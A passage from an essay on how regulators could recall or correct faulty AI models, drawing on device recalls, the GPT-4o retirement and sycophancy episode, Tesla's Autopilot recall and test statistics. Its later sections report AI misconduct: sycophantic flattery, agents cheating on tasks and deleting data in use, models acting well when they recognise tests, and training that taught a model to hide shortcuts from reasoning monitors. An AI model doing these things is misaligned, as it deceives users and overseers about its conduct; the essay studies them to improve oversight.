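The individual injuries are equally serious in both columns, but the filter is the best response to the smaller flaw and withdrawal is the best response to the larger one. Retraining alone does badly in both cases because people keep getting hurt for eight weeks, so a company shouldn't be able to satisfy a duty to act quickly just by starting work on a better model.

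The harm from withdrawal is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If users can switch to a similar chatbot without the flaw, that harm could be close to zero. If they switch to one with a worse flaw, withdrawal may not reduce harm at all. A regulator could avoid guessing by using the grade to set how much the risk must fall and how quickly. The company would then choose the action and justify it. It could not respond to a life-threatening flaw with a warning unless it could show that the warning worked.

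Businesses that have built a model into their products are in a similar position to the hospitals. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance. When the provider restricts a model, these customers could keep special access, move to an older version, or switch to ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service make an exception for emergencies. Otherwise a provider might bring back a dangerous model to avoid breaking its contracts.

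### The removal of GPT-4o

People can react strongly when a company takes away a model they use every day, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't present the removal as a safety measure, so the case is evidence about the drawbacks of withdrawal but not its benefits.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It restored the model for paying subscribers after strong objections from users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later wrote that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports.

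OpenAI gave notice on January 29, 2026, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. By then, the company had added ways to adjust the warmth of its newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, so if the percentage applies to all of them, about 900,000 people a day were still choosing the model. If OpenAI counted free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the percentage understates its popularity among people who could.

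Users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the protest partly to the newer model's colder personality. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that some people posting under the hashtag #keep4o called GPT-4o an accessibility aid, and that one described it as "vital support" for people with chronic illness or disabilities. These posts show that some users felt a serious loss, but not how many were harmed.

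A regulator would find this kind of protest hard to interpret. If a model makes people emotionally dependent, the users who object most to losing it may include those it harms most. Their distress is still real, and a sudden withdrawal could hurt them. This is the closest parallel to the implant, because both keeping the product and removing it are risky. Advance notice and a gradual transition seem sensible for dependence, but they would be dangerous for a chatbot that recommends fatal insulin doses.

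Keeping an old model available has drawbacks too. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that each additional model needs its own support, evaluation and safety monitoring. A company that keeps a model with a known flaw for the people who depend on it should also have to keep monitoring that model.

### How far the provider's control extends

The retirement also shows that withdrawing a model is rarely a single step. Organizations with business or education accounts kept GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until April 3, seven weeks longer than other ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model also stayed available through the API, which lets other companies' software use it. ChatGPT's voice mode, which runs on a different model with a similar base, didn't change.

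Such exceptions matter little in an ordinary retirement, but in a safety withdrawal each one could keep the harmful behavior in use. The provider would therefore have to list every product and related model that might share the fault. It can change a hosted model for everyone at once only if it knows everywhere the model runs. Partner companies may also hold their own copies, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to address this before an incident.

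Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as a clinic's past replies to patients. Correcting the original model doesn't correct these fine-tuned versions. If the provider hosts both the original and the customer's version, it can put the same filter in front of both or withdraw the customer's version. A lasting fix may require the customer to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test it again. That could take a small clinic weeks, and the further training can weaken the safety behavior that the provider has just added. The Code's definition of a model can include fine-tuned versions, so a company that signs it can't assume that its responsibility ends with the original.

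With an open-weight model, the provider loses most of the options in the table. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the provider's filter or instructions, and can ignore a recall. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

Some duties would still make sense:

- End official downloads, so that the developer stops supplying new copies. Copies on other sites would remain.
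- Warn the websites that distribute the model and the companies that run it for others. Where most people use a model through a few large hosts, those hosts could apply a filter or switch versions for all their customers.
- Publish a corrected version, with an explanation of the fault and a test that operators can run on their own copies and fine-tuned versions.
- Release a filter that operators can add themselves. The Code already lists offering safety tools to others among its examples of safety measures.

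How well these duties work depends on whether the people running the model want the behavior to stop. A hospital that runs an open-weight chatbot has every reason to replace a version that recommends dangerous insulin doses, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon will want to keep a version that provides it. The same notice could therefore work well against accidental harm but be almost useless against deliberate misuse, and it might even draw attention to the dangerous version.

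A recall of an open-weight model could never reach every copy, but developers could fulfill a duty based on the FDA's standard for closing a recall, which is "all reasonable efforts." That duty would need to continue after the official downloads end. Under the Code, developers must monitor a model after release until they stop making it available, so a developer could argue that removing the download page ends its duty to watch for harm from copies already downloaded.

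The most effective precaution comes before a model's parameters are published. The Code suggests that a provider can hold them back at first and expand access gradually as it learns how people use the model. If a fault is discovered during that period, the provider can still correct it for everyone.

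## Telling users, customers and the public

A provider can correct a hosted model overnight, but only a notice can help someone who wrote down the wrong insulin dose it gave them last week. Device regulators' decades of experience with notices suggests that sending one is much easier than getting the right people to read it and respond sensibly.

### Notices in device recalls

The depth of a recall determines how far beyond the manufacturer's direct customers the notice must go. According to the FDA's staff handbook, a Class I recall generally extends to consumers or users, a Class II recall to retailers and a Class III recall to wholesalers, although a company's strategy doesn't have to follow the class. The FDA expects customers who have resold the product to pass the notice on in writing, and a mention in a monthly sales bulletin isn't enough.

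Under the current federal rule, eCFR's *Recall communications*, a notice should be brief and contain no promotional material or irrelevant qualifications. The company should write again to people who don't respond.

The FDA's *Public Warning and Notification of Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7* (2019) reserves public warnings for urgent situations in which a product is seriously dangerous and other ways of stopping its use seem inadequate. The agency generally wants a warning in Class I recalls and in some urgent Class II recalls. One of its examples, a home-use device that could give the wrong dose of a drug, closely resembles the chatbot with the insulin advice.

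The warning should contain everything an ordinary notice does, plus the number and type of injuries so far. If people have been hurt, the company shouldn't use phrases that play down the danger, such as "an abundance of caution". The company generally has 24 hours to publish the warning after the FDA tells it that one is appropriate, and the FDA can publish its own if the company's is late or inadequate.

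In an ordinary recall, though, the FDA can't force a company to change its notices. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes cases in which the FDA wanted a manufacturer to contact patients but the manufacturer thought telling their doctors was enough. Unless it ordered the recall itself, the FDA could only encourage the manufacturer to do more.

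The European field safety notice has firmer legal backing. Under Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must explain the risk without understating it, list everything users need to do, and write in the languages each country requires. "Users" includes lay people as well as health professionals. Except in urgent cases, a national authority can comment on the draft before the manufacturer sends it. The Regulation also provides for a public database of these notices.

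### Effectiveness checks

The federal rule on recall strategy, which FindLaw reproduces, sets five levels of checks a company can use to confirm that recipients got the notice and acted on it. The last two columns apply these levels to the 85,863 copies of the t:connect app and the 333 copies of Dexcom's Android app, assuming one user per copy.

| Level | Share of recipients the company contacts | t:connect | Dexcom Android app |
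|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 85,863 | 333 |
| B | More than 10% but not all | Over 8,586 | Over 33 |
| C | 10% | About 8,586 | About 33 |
| D | 2% | About 1,717 | About 7 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The rule doesn't tie any level to a recall class. The company proposes a level in its strategy, and the FDA can recommend a different one. GAO points out that manufacturers don't have to make these checks unless the FDA has ordered the recall. The FDA also makes its own audit checks, though not normally for Class III. Its officials told GAO that they often skip in-person checks because they don't have enough staff.

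A high level of checking can be less thorough than it looks, because it applies only at the recall's chosen depth. If a recall extends only as far as retailers, a Level A check involves contacting every retailer but no patients.

Level D would be enough to measure how well the t:connect notice worked. With 1,717 randomly chosen users, the company could estimate the share who had installed the update to within about 2.4 percentage points, if they all replied. But the check wouldn't help the 84,146 users the company didn't contact. For the Dexcom app, Level D would mean contacting only seven people, too few even for a rough estimate. When a fault can kill, contacting everyone seems the only sensible choice, and an AI provider could do this easily because its software can record who has opened a message.

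### How many people a notice reaches

Medical device manufacturers usually can't contact patients directly because they don't know who the patients are, so they leave that to hospitals and doctors, according to the FDA's discussion paper *Medical Device Recalls* (2021). *Home-use Device Recalls*, from the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, describes this process as far less reliable for people who receive care at home.

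A small survey from 2006 and 2007 gives some idea of how well news of recalls reaches patients. Of 61 heart patients in Baltimore, 11 (18%) had not heard of any recent recalls of pacemakers or defibrillators, according to HealthDay's *Heart Device Recipients Often Not Aware of Recalls*. About half had learned of the recalls from the media and only 24% from their doctor.

The best recent evidence comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which had to contact patients after Philips recalled its breathing machines in 2021. *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* (Belkora, Fields and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agency used records of devices and supplies to identify 725,145 veterans who probably had a recalled machine. The agency emailed them up to three times, and 51% of the emails were opened, compared with its usual 15%. It also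 had letters printed for 201,884 veterans it couldn't reach by email. Few organizations have such good records or are trusted as much by the people they contact, so most companies would probably have a lower open rate.

People who open an email may not act on it, and there is much less evidence on how many do. Belkora and colleagues didn't evaluate whether the veterans' response succeeded. The FDA paper cites the Consumer Product Safety Commission's finding that direct notice is the most effective kind, which at least favors personal messages over press releases.

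A notice that reaches everyone can also do a lot of damage if its instructions are wrong. Philips first told people with sleep apnea to stop using its recalled machines, although untreated sleep apnea can be dangerous too. About five months into the recall, after doctors raised concerns, the company added advice to consult a physician.

### Finding the people a model affected

The FDA's guidance counts people who buy a product online as direct customers, and a chatbot provider's registered users are in much the same position. The provider can message all of them within hours, but it is harder to work out which of them received a harmful answer.

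Suppose that 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about insulin doses while a fault was active, and 500 of them got a dangerous answer. The 100,000 and the 500 are invented. Suppose also that software searching these users' conversations flags 90% of the 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500.

| Who gets the message | People messaged | Affected people among them | Share of recipients affected |
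|---|---|---|---|
| Every weekly user | 1.2 billion | 500 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Everyone who asked about insulin doses | 100,000 | 500 | 1 in 200 |
| Everyone the software flags | 1,445 | 450 | About 1 in 3 |

The company could message every user without searching anyone's conversations, but almost nobody who got the message would need it. Both narrower options require the company to search people's private conversations about their health. A company that already scans conversations for signs of danger could build on that, but users may reasonably object to a new search. The search would be easier to justify if software did most of it and the company used the results only for the notice, then deleted them.

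For a life-threatening fault, messaging all 100,000 people seems best, because the flagged list omits 50 of the people in danger. The provider could also show a warning the next time anyone asks about insulin. That requires no search of old conversations but misses people who never ask again. Some conversations can't be searched, because the user has deleted them or a business customer's contract forbids the provider from storing them.

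Even an accurate notice can violate someone's privacy. An email with "insulin" in the subject line could reveal a diagnosis to anyone who shares the computer. A neutral email that asks the user to log in would avoid this, although fewer people might open it.

Providers can't use account records to find people harmed by someone else's use of a system. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell an employer that a job applicant committed fraud, and the applicant may never have used the chatbot. The provider should correct the claim with the employer, who has an account and can still change the hiring decision. It should also tell the applicant if it can identify them safely.

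Victims of sexual images are harder to notify, because the account belongs to the person who made the image and the provider often won't know who is in it. Searching for the victim by face would be a further intrusion, and notifying the account holder might prompt them to destroy evidence. The best general solution is probably a public notice with an easy way to ask for help, followed by direct contact once a victim comes forward or the police identify one.

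### From the provider to the end user

Many people use a model through another company's app. Suppose a clinic offers its patients an app that a small developer built on a provider's model. The provider knows the developer, the developer knows the clinic, and perhaps only the clinic knows who the patients are.

The chain from model provider to developer to clinic to patient resembles a device supply chain, and the same division of labor would mostly work. The provider should notify every developer and host that uses the affected version, including those whose apps seem harmless, because it may not know what they use the model for. The developer should check whether its app shares the fault and notify the clinic. The clinic should then tell the patients, since it can explain the risk and knows which of them inject insulin. Where no institution stands between an app and its users, the developer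 should tell the users directly.

Customers also have to report problems to their suppliers. If the clinic discovers the dangerous advice first, it should tell the developer, who should tell the provider, because other apps may have the same problem.

A notice won't reach everyone affected if one company in the chain fails to pass it on. Device manufacturers face this problem when a distributor refuses to reveal its customers. The FDA's handbook lets the agency make audit checks itself in such cases, and its guidance on public warnings encourages companies to name the businesses they supplied. The provider of a hosted model can require each developer to confirm within a day or two that it has passed on an urgent notice. If a developer doesn't reply, the provider could restrict that developer's access to the faulty version and name its app in a public warning.

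The notice also has to make sense to the end user. The FDA paper suggests that patients mainly want to know whether a recall affects them, how worried they should be and what they should do. Patients can check a device's serial number to see whether it has been recalled, but few people know which model version an app used on a given day. A notice about a model should therefore give the app's name, the dates and the kind of question that produced the bad answer.

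### Reasons to withhold a notice

Some notices could teach people how to misuse a model, for example by revealing how to phrase a question so that a chatbot helps with a biological weapon. The public notice could leave out the phrasing and describe the type of harm and the correction, while the regulator and other developers get the full account. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to its maker in private and publish the details after a fix is available, and AI providers could also wait for a fix before publishing details.

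This works less well for an open-weight model, because old copies stay vulnerable after the developer publishes a corrected version. The technical details may then have to stay private for years. If nobody is known to have misused a capability, there may also be no user to warn, and a public notice would mainly advertise the weakness. But patients need to know about the insulin fault, and that information is of little use to an attacker. A company should have to justify withholding each detail separately.

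A notice may also alarm people who are already in distress. More than half of the patients in the Baltimore survey expected to be very worried if their device was recalled. KevinMD (2012), a blog by physicians, describes a study that compared 61 patients whose heart devices had been recalled with 41 others. Patients under a Class I recall had a lower quality of life, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the notice from that of living with a device that might fail. Some worry is useful if it gets people to see a doctor.

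In medicine, the message usually goes through someone who can discuss it with the patient. The Veterans Health Administration invited its patients to talk to a sleep specialist about whether to keep using the machine. An article from the surgeons' association AAOS argues that orthopedic surgeons have an ethical responsibility to tell patients when a recall affects a device they implanted. This approach would suit a chatbot that a clinic provides, but the provider of a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't know whether a user has a doctor.

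If the user is a child, the company could notify a parent or guardian instead. That could be dangerous if the child had told the chatbot about abuse at home, so a trained person should review the conversation before the company contacts anyone. An adult in distress should get a short message that doesn't quote the conversation and offers a way to reach a person. If the chatbot encouraged suicide, the message should also list crisis services. These precautions may delay a notice by hours or days, but the company should still send one.

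If notices are frequent, people stop reading them. The FDA paper warns that a stream of minor updates could become "background noise" in which patients miss the critical ones. The FDA handled 1,078 device recalls in 2020 but posted plain summaries of only 33. GAO reports that the agency lists the rest in databases, and that since 2022 people have been able to subscribe to alerts for recalls that match their keywords.

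AI providers could follow the same pattern by logging all corrections publicly and sending personal messages only to people who may need to act. Capping the number of messages would be a bad idea, because the later ones can matter most. Tandem's users needed to hear in August 2024 that the first patch might not have stopped the battery drain. GAO also cites research on a pacemaker recall in which failures increased after the first notice, but nobody told patients directly.

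### What AI laws require

AI incident laws in the EU, California and New York mostly require companies to inform regulators, not the people affected. Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify users after a serious incident. From 2027, California will publish annual anonymized summaries of the reports it receives under SB 53, but a person who received dangerous advice couldn't tell from such a summary that it concerned them.

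Article 20 of the AI Act has the closest thing to a recall notice. If a high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act, its provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, "deployers", the organizations that use the system in their work. Under this requirement, a notice would reach the clinic but not its patients. The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 or later. Separately, the EU's general market surveillance rules let an authority make a company alert end users at risk, but the authority has to decide to use that power.

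Other laws require disclosure whether or not an incident has occurred. California's SB 243 makes operators of companion chatbots publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal users. Those procedures may help someone choose a chatbot, but users won't learn from them that last month's version gave dangerous replies.

Data protection law is much stricter about telling people. Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must inform the people affected if a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it must make an equally effective public announcement instead. The rule might cover an AI agent that deletes customer records, since the loss of personal data can count as a breach. It wouldn't cover the insulin advice. A European user could therefore have a right to hear from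 the company that their conversation about insulin had leaked, but might not have a right to hear that the dose it recommended was potentially fatal.

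## Model updates and proof that a fix works

An update is the usual remedy in a software recall, but it can also cause harm or fail to remove it. One update to the t:connect app started draining users' pump batteries, and the next didn't completely stop the drain.

Providers also update models faster than regulators usually work. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks. The FDA posted the five app recalls 30 to 42 days after the companies told their users. In that time, a provider could replace a faulty model version, and the regulator would be grading a version that nobody can use anymore.

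### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them far too much, then withdrew it within days. It published a short explanation on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

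Such ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations also seems to have made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI made this early diagnosis about a week after the release, and outsiders didn't have the training data to check it.

The update had passed through four kinds of checks:

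| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in use | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Didn't stop the release |
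| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk internally for a while and its Model Spec discourages the behavior. The company gave good test results more weight than a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and chief executive Sam Altman said paying users would follow later on April 29, according to The Decoder (2025). Some people had the faulty version for about five days, when ChatGPT had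 500 million weekly users.

Nobody knows how many users the model hurt. OpenAI acknowledged that it had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

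A severity grade could hardly have made OpenAI act faster. An FDA hazard evaluation normally takes two working days, so a committee that started on Monday morning would have finished at about the same time as the rollback. A regulator could still have helped answer the remaining questions, such as whether the rollback had worked and whether the next update would bring the flattery back.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but neither of its accounts gives a measurement of sycophancy before, during or after the episode. Returning to a known version is good evidence that the sudden increase was gone, but much weaker evidence that the remaining sycophancy was harmless, since Cheng and colleagues found excessive agreement across 11 models, including GPT-4o.

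OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected little to change, so a user who noticed a difference had no easy way to find out why.

### Approving changes in advance

A US device manufacturer generally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for software that improves through retraining on new data. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve some changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan.

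The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker might commit to releasing the new version only if that version finds at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of test images.

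In its guidance on these plans, the FDA also asks manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all the planned changes. That requirement alone probably wouldn't have prevented what went wrong with GPT-4o. OpenAI did test the combined model, and it passed because none of the tests measured sycophancy. A plan can only include tests that somebody has thought of, but a regulator might have thought to test for sycophancy after reading the Model Spec, which tells models to avoid it.

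Change control plans also work best when the changes are narrow. Retraining the X-ray program should affect how it reads X-rays, whereas retraining a chatbot can change how it responds on almost any subject. A plan covering every chatbot update would probably be too vague to mean much. It would be more practical for the provider and the regulator to agree in advance on emergency corrections, including which filters and rollbacks need no prior approval and which tests a lasting fix must pass. Then they wouldn't have to negotiate these terms while people are getting hurt.

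Some AI devices need correction after they are approved. In August 2025, Lee and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Health Forum* of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls were concentrated among devices with little or no clinical validation, which suggests that better testing would have caught some of the faults before release. The recalled devices averaged about three recalls each, though these may have been for different faults or for faults outside the AI.

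### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Carmakers also correct software remotely, and one of their largest recalls shows that an update can reach nearly every product even when it is unclear whether the fix works. Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, but the driver has to keep paying attention. Tesla recalled about two million cars on December 12, 2023, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

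The case resembles a chatbot more closely than most device recalls do, because the danger came from how people responded to a system that was otherwise running normally. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

The update spread quickly, and by the standard of an FDA effectiveness check the recall was very successful. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 1,821,966 corrected cars, or 90% of the total, by the end of the first quarter of 2024, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025.

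But on April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. It also notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had meanwhile released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and the agency wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

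The 20 crashes are fairly weak evidence that the fix failed, because Autopilot was in use in a very large number of cars and the count doesn't show whether crashes became rarer after the update. NHTSA's tests are more informative. The update was supposed to improve the warnings to drivers, but when the agency covered the camera that watches the driver, it couldn't find any difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

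Better warnings might still not have been enough. The researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that people's minds wander once a system takes over the steering, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed the inquiry by December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

The same problems could easily arise with a chatbot. Users can give ChatGPT standing instructions, and after the sycophancy episode OpenAI planned to offer a choice of personalities. A person who liked the flattery could try to get it back by asking for constant support. Tests of a fix should include the settings that users are likely to choose, as well as the default. A before-and-after comparison like NHTSA's also requires the old version, so the provider has another reason to keep a copy.

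### How many tests a fix needs

Suppose a provider has corrected the chatbot that recommended fatal insulin doses, and the new version answers n test questions without a single dangerous dose. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tests may have missed a rare failure. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

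(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, the provider needs about 300 tests with no failures. This number is 3 divided by the failure rate, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If one test fails, the total number of tests needed for the same claim rises by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
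|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The required failure rate depends on how many people are exposed and how often a bad response leads to serious harm. An estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one bad response in 10,000 leads to serious harm, as in the middle scenario, keeping expected serious harms among these users below one a year requires a failure rate of about 1 in 9,400. Demonstrating that rate takes about 28,000 tests without a failure. If one bad response in 1,000 leads to serious harm, it takes about 281,000.

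Current public tests are much smaller. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker whose measures include how often AI agents cheat on tasks. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

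Fewer than 300,000 runs are enough to tell those two models apart. But both scores would fit a test of 250 runs per model. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in two runs, and its true cheating rate could be as high as about 2.5%, which would be far too high for an agent that handles customer records all day.

Running 300,000 short conversations is affordable for a large AI company, but checking them is harder. If a clinician spent two minutes on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person. The company would have to use software for most of the checking and have people review the conversations it flags. If the software misses one bad response in ten, the required number of tests rises to about 333,000. When experts disagree about what a bad response is, as the three psychiatrists did, a result of "no failures" may depend on which experts the company asked.

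The company also has to report the fixes that failed. Suppose it tries 14 fixes, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. If the regulator sees only the successful test, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

A regulator could set a looser limit at first. If a chatbot responds badly to 3% of people in crisis, 1,000 tests without a bad response are enough to show that a correction has cut the rate at least tenfold. That result could justify keeping the model in service while the company gathers evidence for the stricter limit.

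### Why the real number is higher

The 3/n rule assumes that each test is an independent sample from the situations the model will face. Test sets for AI models rarely meet that condition. A company might write 300 scenarios and run each 1,000 times, for a total of 300,000 tests. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and the company can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

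The truth is usually in between. A standard approximation for the effective number of tests is

effective tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and r is the correlation between the results of repeats. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the 300,000 tests are worth about 27,000, and the upper bound is about 1 in 9,100. Writing more scenarios would help far more than repeating the same ones.

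Long conversations are also harder to test. If a model fails once in every 100,000 messages, and the risk is the same for each message, it fails in about one in 500 conversations of 200 messages. But the risk may rise as a conversation continues. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For emotional conversations, each test should therefore be a whole conversation, perhaps spread over several days to include the model's memory. At 200 messages each, 300,000 such tests would require 60 million messages, and software would have to play the user in nearly all of the tests. If the simulated user gives up too early or never changes the subject, a test could miss important failures.

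People also change how they use a model after testing ends. OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. Suppose the tests cover 99% of what users do, and the model fails once in 100 times in the remaining 1%. Those failures alone produce an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit the company thought it had met with 300,000 tests.

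Models that recognize tests are a harder problem, because adding more tests of the same kind may not help. OpenAI has published examples in which a model speculates about whether hidden tests will run on its work, or whether a monitor will notice that it broke an instruction. If a model recognizes 90% of the 300,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 30,000 provide evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If it recognizes all of them, the tests provide no such evidence.

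Real conversations avoid some of these problems. A provider can replay past conversations through the corrected model, with users' permission or after removing anything that identifies them. These conversations are varied and realistic, but the people in them can't react to the new answers. The provider can also release the fix to a small share of users and watch for failures. With 1.8 million people a week in the group at risk, a release to 10% of them would cover 180,000 people in the first week. But every failure would involve a real person, so the provider should release a fix this way only after it has done well in tests.

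### Fixes that hide the behavior

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A result that Google published in October 2026 shows that this reasoning can be misleading when used as proof that a correction has worked.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, analyzes a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

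If the signs in the solutions are a good measure, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would take about 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to about 46. A company that judged the fix by the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement in a problem that was probably getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely reason the model left more shortcuts unmentioned.

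One small run can't establish how often this happens, and there is some evidence that the damage isn't inevitable. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some recent models, but argued that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Companies don't always know that the accident has happened, though. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward when training Claude Mythos. The same technical error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A provider that offers a model's reasoning as evidence of a fix should at least have to check whether training ever rewarded or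 penalized that reasoning, and disclose what it finds.

If a company trains a chatbot to satisfy a program that detects encouragement of suicide, and then uses the same program to prove the fix works, the chatbot may have learned only to avoid the phrases the program recognizes. The regulator should have some tests that the company has never used in training, and those tests should measure what the model did. For the agent that deletes customer records, the test should check whether the records still exist, regardless of what the agent wrote about them.

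### When to close a case

After a fix passes, the regulator has to decide when to close the case. The FDA closes a recall once "all reasonable efforts" have been made to remove or correct the product, though the GAO audit found that it closes many recalls late. A developer can withdraw a faulty hosted model from all use in a day. Under the FDA's standard, a regulator could have closed the GPT-4o case on April 29, 2025, three days before OpenAI explained in detail what had gone wrong.

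A case about a harmful behavior should carry over to the model's next version. Otherwise, a company could close the case by releasing a new model with the same flaw, even unintentionally. Successive models often share training methods and reward signals. Companies also train new models on answers that older ones wrote, and a trait can pass to the new model even after the company has filtered out the visibly bad examples.

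There are good arguments against carrying an open case over to a new model. The new model may have little in common with the old one, and a behavior like flattery never disappears completely, so a case could stay open for as long as the company exists. A company that investigated its own model and reported a problem would have an open case with each new version, while a competitor that never investigated would have none. That would discourage the early reports that the scheme depends on.

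A fixed limit on the failure rate would deal with much of this, because the company would know what it had to achieve. The regulator could mark a case as "corrected" when the fix is in use and has passed its tests, and close it when the next major version passes them too. GPT-4o had a major update about every ten weeks, so this would have added only a few months. If the company has no new version planned, a set period of monitoring could replace the second test. The regulator would also have to confirm that the company had told the people who needed to know, because releasing a new version does not inform them.

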